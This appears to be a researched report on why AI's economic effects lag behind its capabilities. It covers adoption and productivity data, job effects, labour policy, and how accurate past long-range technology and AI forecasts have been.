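Slides for a World Bank conference by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

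| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | Unreliable results |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adjustment | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

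A benchmark shows little about the later rows. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

Many jobs also need AI to be right almost every time. If a payroll run has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole run right only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Unreliable tools are sometimes adopted anyway. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes an older AI tool for predicting sepsis that 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced since 2017. A study then found that the tool performed poorly, and much of the benefit expected from adopting it had not followed.

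Liability slows the riskiest uses most. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those figures are old, but doctors are still responsible for wrong diagnoses. Fortune (2025) similarly argues that employers' AI projects stall when individual workers are left to judge the output and bear the risk.

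Even a reliable product may speed up only a small part of a process. If a planning application takes 100 days, with 10 for officials' work and 90 for public consultation and notice periods, an AI that makes the officials five times as fast cuts the total only to 92 days. To shorten the other 90 days, the government would have to change the law.

Infrastructure also adds costs. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), separates the cost of running AI from the hard-to-observe cost of connecting it to a company's own systems. Computing has become much cheaper per chip, but memory is in short supply.

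### Electric motors

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay. Around 1900, most factories had one huge steam engine, which drove closely packed machines through overhead shafts and belts. In the economic historian Paul David's account, summarised in Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email*, owners often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else. They took decades to give each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the building around the work. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman that the large productivity gains also took decades.

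The comparison is only partly convincing. Electric power required new generators, wires and buildings, whereas most offices can already reach an AI model through the computers they have. That removes one cause of delay, but offices still have to redesign jobs, which was the change factories were slowest to make.

### Does AI help programmers?

METR tested the product stage directly in a trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed their upcoming tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

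METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, based on newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The low estimates of coding speed-up in the AI Futures Project's calculation are based on these results.

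METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than measured, since some keen users of AI stayed away and 30–50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. So the trial gives only weak evidence of how much AI helped, though METR's conversations with participants suggest that the slowdown had turned into a gain by early 2026.

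The lag between good coding scores and a useful product was about a year. If the whole process will take decades, most of the delay must come later, in adoption and adjustment.

### Adoption and profits in 2026

Census Bureau figures show that 25.0% of US business establishments were using AI in early December 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs report described in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms were using it, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). If that growth continues in a straight line, half of businesses will be using AI in early 2030. If it follows an S-shaped curve, they will reach that share in 2029. Both dates could be too early, because growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Census figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the bureau broadened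 its question that month and the measured share jumped from about 10% to 18%.

Firms can adopt AI without using it heavily. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

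A rough calculation shows why the gains are hard to see:

productivity gain = share of working hours spent with AI × extra output in those hours

According to Narayanan's slides, generative AI is used in 0.5–3.5% of US working hours and raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies 25% more output in each of those hours. On the same assumption, using it for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week would raise labour productivity by about 0.9%. If that gain were spread over three years, it would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changes national productivity.

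The gap between individual and company also appears in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's profits, about the same share as in 2025. About a fifth said running costs had limited their use of AI. Among the 6% whose organisations gained most, nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the lesson of the factories, although successful companies may also have more money and better managers to carry out a redesign.

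### Jobs and productivity

Businesses have adopted AI faster than they predicted, but fewer have cut jobs because of it than expected to. In the Census survey, adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had expected six months earlier. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had. The share expecting cuts over the next year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

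Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That count leaves out jobs that companies never advertise. Using a model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Neither number is large for a country where payrolls routinely rise or fall by tens of thousands in a month. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had increased their employment, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference.

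The clearest warning sign is an American study's finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may explain at least part of the decline.

The evidence from productivity is also ambiguous. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026), Imas took a large upward revision of the national figures as a sign that AI's gains had begun to show. Carollo, Crane and colleagues disagree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June 2026. They think the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Soto and colleagues compare three groups of industries by their exposure to AI. If AI were already driving the national figure, productivity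 in the most exposed industries should be pulling away from the rest. It has grown faster there, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady over time.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that measured improvements at US firms lagged behind the ones executives perceived. The benefits may not have shown up in the accounts yet, or the executives may be overestimating them, as METR's programmers did.

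### What economists expect from rapid progress

If effects lag behind capabilities, even very capable AI should change the economy gradually. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in the Chicago Fed working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about this between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, then made new forecasts for three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The scenario specifies only what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

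These are the median forecasts of yearly economic growth:

| Group | 2025–29, expected | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, expected | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, and one growing at 3.5% doubles in 20. The economists were therefore forecasting a substantial change, but far less than the explosive growth that some AI researchers expect. They were also unsure of their forecast, and their typical range for annual growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

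Employment would change more visibly. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI. When the groups assumed no particular scenario, they all expected only the small decline that an ageing population would bring anyway.

The study found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This is the most important result for planners, because a finance ministry that knew the exact date of every capability milestone up to 2030 would still face most of the disagreement about growth and jobs.

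That finding has a weakness, because the scenarios fix AI's abilities only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. If two economists agreed about 2030 but disagreed about the next twenty years of AI research, the method would tend to count this as a disagreement about economic effects. Also, only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, although reweighting the economists to match those invited made little difference.

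### Why the lag could be shorter

Critics of the lag view point out that AI is already spreading faster than electricity did. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories, according to Buteau's summary of David's figures. A quarter of American businesses were using AI four years after ChatGPT's launch. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models have grown so fast that they already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

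Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access to a technology is a poor measure of its use. After its quick start, ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. But use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the model automatically. That counts against their argument, because a better product increased use without users needing decades to change their habits.

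More capable AI could remove other obstacles too. An agent that writes software can connect itself to a company's old databases, which used to be a job for consultants. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house. New companies might matter even more, since they have no old workflow to redesign. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. If such firms take customers from established ones, the economy can reorganise even if most existing companies don't.

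This argument works better for reliability and cost than for law. Making a model more intelligent doesn't give it a medical licence or shorten a consultation period. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. Governments can change rules quickly under enough pressure, but nobody can predict from capability trends when they will.

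The deepest disagreement is about whether AI must be used in the real world to improve. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress will depend on feedback from real use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn on roads. If AI can automate AI research inside a laboratory, slow adoption by customers will no longer limit its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens. In 2025 they thought researchers were "nowhere close" to automating AI research, but METR's assessment of Anthropic has made that judgement much harder to defend.

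### Which policies can follow effects

Security policy can't wait for measured effects, because the obstacles that slow a hospital or a bank hardly affect an attacker. An attack that works only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The threat of malpractice suits also doesn't slow criminals, and a small gang has no departments to reorganise. A response may have to come very early. The cryptographic weaknesses that emerged in December 2026 were found with the help of models that AI companies had not yet released. Security agencies therefore need a timeline with a one-year stage that forecasts capabilities.

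For the longer stages, Narayanan advises investing in whatever becomes more valuable as automation spreads, such as AI training for workers, digital public records and energy supply. These take a long time to put in place but would be useful at almost any speed of adoption.

Labour policy can follow effects, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, but it matters which effects a government tracks. US employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. A retraining fund that opened only when the monthly count passed 10,000 would have been open in May and shut in October, though the change may have reflected what companies said more than what they did. Unemployment and hiring among people in their early twenties would be a better guide, because companies seem to be responding to AI by hiring fewer beginners. The puzzle in the Danish data matters less here, because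 a 23-year-old who can't find a first job needs help whether or not AI is the cause.

Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI has to be in place before the employment figures worsen. Karger and colleagues cite a study of a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The study found that the programme shortened unemployment by nearly four months, raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000 and paid for itself. In Karger and colleagues' own survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for workers affected by AI, against 37% for a universal basic income. A government setting up such a programme would also have to decide how much it should be able to expand. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, which would be about 1.1 million jobs if applied to the whole United States. The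 economists' figure for rapid AI progress is ten million jobs by 2050, about nine times as many.

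## How forecasts of other technologies lose accuracy with distance

Planners need long-range forecasts for decisions with long lead times, so they have to know how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Few ten-year AI forecasts are old enough to check, so the best evidence comes from forecasts of older technologies and world politics.

### How small errors compound

Suppose two forecasters agree about where a technology stands today, but one thinks it doubles every four months and the other every seven.

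| Doubling time | Growth after one year | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | 1 billion times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times | 140,000 times |

The first forecast is 2.4 times the second after one year, 14 times after three and more than 7,000 times after ten. The gap widens because the same difference in forecast growth rates compounds each year.

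The gap looks much smaller when the forecasts are compared by date. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, so one forecaster expects it after 40 months and the other after 70, a difference of two and a half years. For a billionfold improvement, the difference is seven and a half years. A planner who needs a date therefore faces a smaller gap than the last column of the table suggests, though the gap between the dates still grows in proportion to the distance.

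### A formula for the growth of errors

Real trends are also uneven because of chance events, such as factory fires or unexpectedly good years for engineers. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such shocks combine with errors in the estimated growth rate. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level.

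The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends it τ years ahead. Measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly changes, the result is:

expected squared error = ((*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3)) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks. Each extra year adds one more shock of the same average size, so their combined squared error grows in proportion to time. The τ²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. More past data makes that error smaller. The factor in front accounts for the forecaster's uncertainty about the typical size of the shocks, and it matters only when *m* is small.

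The typical error is the square root of this figure. With five past changes, as in most of Farmer and Lafond's tests, the typical error is 2 times the one-year error at three years ahead and 5 times at ten. With six changes, the multiples are about 2 and 4.8. Even with unlimited past data, they would be 1.7 and 3.2, because future shocks would still be unpredictable.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They went back to each possible year, projected the trend from the previous five changes and compared the projection with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so typical errors were about 1.4 times as large. The likely reason is that shocks in successive years tend to go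 in the same direction, so they build up faster than independent shocks would. Up to 11 years ahead, progress was not significantly faster or slower than the trend on average.

The uncorrected formula, applied to each technology's own record, gives these typical errors for a forecast ten years ahead:

| Technology | Usual yearly fall in cost | Typical error in cost | The same error in years of progress |
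|---|---|---|---|
| US milk | 2% | 7% | About 3 |
| Solar modules | 10% | A factor of 1.7 | About 6 |
| Transistors | 39% | A factor of 2.4 | About 2 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | A factor of 50 | About 5 |

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks, which makes the cost of DNA sequencing ten years from now almost impossible to forecast. But a 50-fold error in the forecast cost equals only about five years of progress at sequencing's usual rate, so the *date* at which sequencing reaches a given price is no harder to forecast than the equivalent date for solar modules.

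Forecasts with wide ranges can still be useful. In 2013, solar modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond's method, corrected for runs of good and bad years, gives a median of about 30 cents for 2023 and a two-in-three chance of a price between 15 and 62 cents. The top of that range is four times the bottom, which makes budgeting difficult. But Farmer and Lafond also estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, and that was almost all a government needed to know when deciding whether to prepare its grid for cheap solar power.

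### What the formula leaves out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. For several decades, experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of what they turned out to be. Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The formula's good results therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and a planner can't always tell in advance which those will be.

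The model has no separate term for a lasting change in a trend. The errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include the effects of past changes of this kind, but they don't account for a change larger than any in the data, which could happen if AI begins to automate its own development.

AI is also improving faster than the technologies used to test the formula. Among those, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Even METR's slowest estimate has task length growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. Task length also isn't a cost, so the formula is at best a rough guide to how quickly errors in AI forecasts should grow. It can't be used to forecast when someone will invent something new or how many people will use it.

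Modelling what causes costs to fall may improve forecasts only a little. Wright's law, for example, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from this law were only slightly more accurate than simple projections over time. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

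*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six models on ten economic variables. Some of the simplest models gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges 10 and 25 years ahead, though a well-calibrated range can still be too wide to act on.

### Old predictions of new inventions

Most long-range technology forecasts do not extrapolate trends. In 1967, for example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a bizarre mistake. By their average ratings, about 45% had come true. The experts rated "pervasive business use of computers" among the best forecasts and human hibernation for months or years as the worst.

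Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more successes. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they meant something weaker, but found support for the plain reading in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave those odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances of 17% to 83%, so each of the first hundred should have had a chance above 83%. On that reading they were badly overconfident, although they also denied trying to predict any particular part of the future.

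About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, far more than in other fields. Albright advised looking for lasting trends in the underlying technology, especially where falling costs let more people experiment. This is encouraging for AI forecasts, because AI also depends on cheaper computing. But the list had no forecasts from other people for comparison, so we can't tell whether the computing questions were simply easier.

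Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tried to measure accuracy on a larger scale. Researchers took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between the 1960s and 2000 and managed to check 435 of them. These are the success rates:

| Distance | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

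Mullins's results suggest that errors in forecast dates grew roughly in proportion to distance, as in the example of the two doubling times. Success rates were equal across distances, but Mullins usually counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's distance. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine.

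*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that included shorter forecasts, tested nine possible influences on accuracy. It found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a significant effect. According to Mullins, related work for the US Defense Department found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than nearer ones. Fye and colleagues also found that events arrived earlier than forecast as often as later, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts.

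Mullins found that 48% of forecasts based on measured trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the difference could be due to that report's unusually ambitious questions rather than to any advantage of using trends.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, and most people would call that a decent forecast for 12 years ahead. Mullins counted it as a failure because the figure had already passed 55% in 1985, five years "early".

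*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser's wider 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, found that most old forecasts are of little use for judging accuracy. Many are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be. Most old forecasts give no probabilities, and researchers usually have no simple rival forecast to compare them with. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check the results. Muehlhauser found no large, varied collection of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead that avoided all these problems. The poor record is therefore weak evidence that long-range forecasting is impossible, but it also gives planners no reason to trust such forecasts.

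### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a well-known example of a technology that arrived years later than forecast. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, but instead closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Also in 2016, Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2025, LEAP's panellists were still forecasting when self-driving cars would make up 20% of American ride-hailing trips.

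Lyft's president, who forecast the technology's spread through a whole market, missed by much more than Brin, who forecast its first public use. Spreading a service also requires mapping new cities, building fleets and satisfying regulators.

Distance doesn't explain all of these errors. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small service in Austin only in June 2025, with company staff in the cars. This one-year forecast missed by more than Google's five-year forecast. Both companies had a product to promote, and their dates were partly targets. Forecasting only a short distance ahead does little to prevent errors when the forecaster benefits from naming an early date.

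### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

The best-designed test of long-range judgement comes from outside technology. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting probability forecasts from political experts. According to figures in Muehlhauser's review, the experts' forecasts one or two years ahead explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and forecasts mostly three to five years ahead explained about 13%. These published scores show a milder decline than Tetlock later described when he wrote that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out.

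A few of the questions looked much further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that always gives the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Lower Brier scores are better:

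| Years ahead | Nuclear: simple rule | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: simple rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with distance on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Nuclear specialists still did much better than the simple rule after 25 years. They had given the declarations that happened an average probability of 72%, and those that did not 9%. On borders, specialists were no better than anyone else, and most of the forecasters' advantage over the simple rule had disappeared by 25 years.

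This is good evidence that some things are predictable decades ahead, but there isn't much of it. The nuclear result depends on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. Their scale had no option between 0% and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", and acknowledge that sceptics can dismiss the results as easy questions about a calm period. The same nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, against 13% from the others. The specialists scored better because there was no war; if there had been one, the study would have been a warning against trusting experts. AI milestones mostly lack the stability that helped these forecasters, since few things about AI stay the same for 25 years.

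### How the choice of questions distorts the record

Long-range forecasts can even appear more accurate than short-range ones. In an analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon collected 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where people record predictions.

| Distance | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
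| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

The same people scored better on longer-range forecasts, probably because the questions were different. People tend to ask about close elections a month before the vote, but questions about the distant future may concern whether something dramatic will happen, and the answer is usually no.

This can reverse the result. In an invented example, easy questions score 0.05 at short range and 0.08 at long range, while hard ones score 0.20 and 0.24, so accuracy gets worse with distance for both kinds. But if 20% of the short-range questions and 80% of the long-range questions are easy, the average score is 0.17 at short range and 0.11 at long range, which makes the long-range forecasts look more accurate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Rethink Priorities notes that niplav found evidence of it in the same data.

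The choice of which forecasts to study can also make forecasters look less accurate than they are. Kahn and Wiener's list was full of inventions that did not yet exist, and a list of ordinary trends, such as population growth, would probably have scored better. Forecasts of self-driving cars are famous partly because they failed. A collection of well-known predictions will overrepresent such failures, because people tend to forget unremarkable forecasts that came true.

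In Dillon's data, Metaculus forecasts became slightly less accurate with distance, as expected. Across 798 questions, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead and just under 0.17 for longer ones. On both Metaculus and PredictionBook, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap widened with distance. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data, which lowered a 70% forecast to 64% at less than a year ahead and to 49% at more than five years. The correction did not work well on the longer-range forecasts in the other half, so planners shouldn't apply it to their own forecasts.

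Part of that gap may arise because Dillon measured distance as the time from a forecast to its resolution. Suppose that in 2020 two people each predict that a different event will happen by 2030. If the first event happens in 2022 and the second never happens, the first prediction counts as a two-year forecast and the second as a ten-year one. Predictions of events that never happen therefore end up in the longest-range group, even if the forecasters' original probabilities were sound.

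A fairer test keeps the questions the same and varies only how far ahead people forecast, as Metaculus did in its tournament on 30 statistics from Our World in Data. Researchers can already compare the one-year and three-year forecasts with what happened, but the ten-year results will not be available until 2032.

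## How accurate one-year forecasts have been

One-year forecasts can be checked within months, so some forecasts about AI have already been scored. The best-documented test is a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counted 421 respondents.

AI Digest recruited the forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts or of the public. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their outlook was therefore closer to that of *AI 2027*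 than to that of the typical economist.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The first five rows are benchmarks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. Annualised revenue is recent sales projected over a full year. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome, so a well-calibrated group should score about 80%.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
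|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
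| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. But there were only five outcomes, and fewer than 150 people gave a valid range for each question.

Some of the medians are less impressive than they look. The FrontierMath median was nearly exact partly because forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low, while later ones were about 10% too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was only seven points too high, but respondents expected a 16-point gain and the actual gain was nine points. Most of OSWorld's tasks were changed in July, so its starting value and outcome are not strictly comparable.

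The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions attracts scrutiny.

### Why revenue and public concern were harder

Epoch AI attributes the weaker forecasts of real-world effects to respondents having less good data to extrapolate from. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a series of earlier scores, and AI companies work directly on raising those scores. Revenue also depends on customers, and public concern depends on other news.

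The difference is partly an effect of scale, however. A percentage score can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can look, while revenue has no ceiling. Converting the scores to odds removes that limit. Respondents then missed Cybench by a factor of 2.8 and OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified by about 1.7 or 1.8, compared with 1.9 for revenue. The ranges in the last column are a better comparison because they don't depend on the scale, and by that measure the revenue forecast is still clearly the worst.

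About half of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. AI Digest gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times as much. The rest of the error came from underestimated growth. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents had seen, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, so actual growth was also 1.4 times the forecast. Planners can't easily prevent the growth error, but they can check the date of a starting figure in a few minutes.

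Respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems, but it barely rose. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models:

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
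| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge accuracy, since even if the forecast probabilities were exactly right, all three events would happen about 12% of the time, assuming they were independent. Epoch AI thinks the weapons forecast was too low mainly because respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. Many doubted that AI could develop truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents didn't expect AI to provide that either.

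Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts scored slightly worse, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. This comparison may be the most important result for long-range planning, though one year of results could not show which group was right about 2030. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast, but doubt that the scores are a good measure of whether machines can replace workers.

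### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public did worse on benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with results up to October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He also scored his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
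|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32%, higher than most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | About $100 billion by July 2026 |

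The forecasts for FrontierMath are the clearest failure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. AI passed both scores about four years early.

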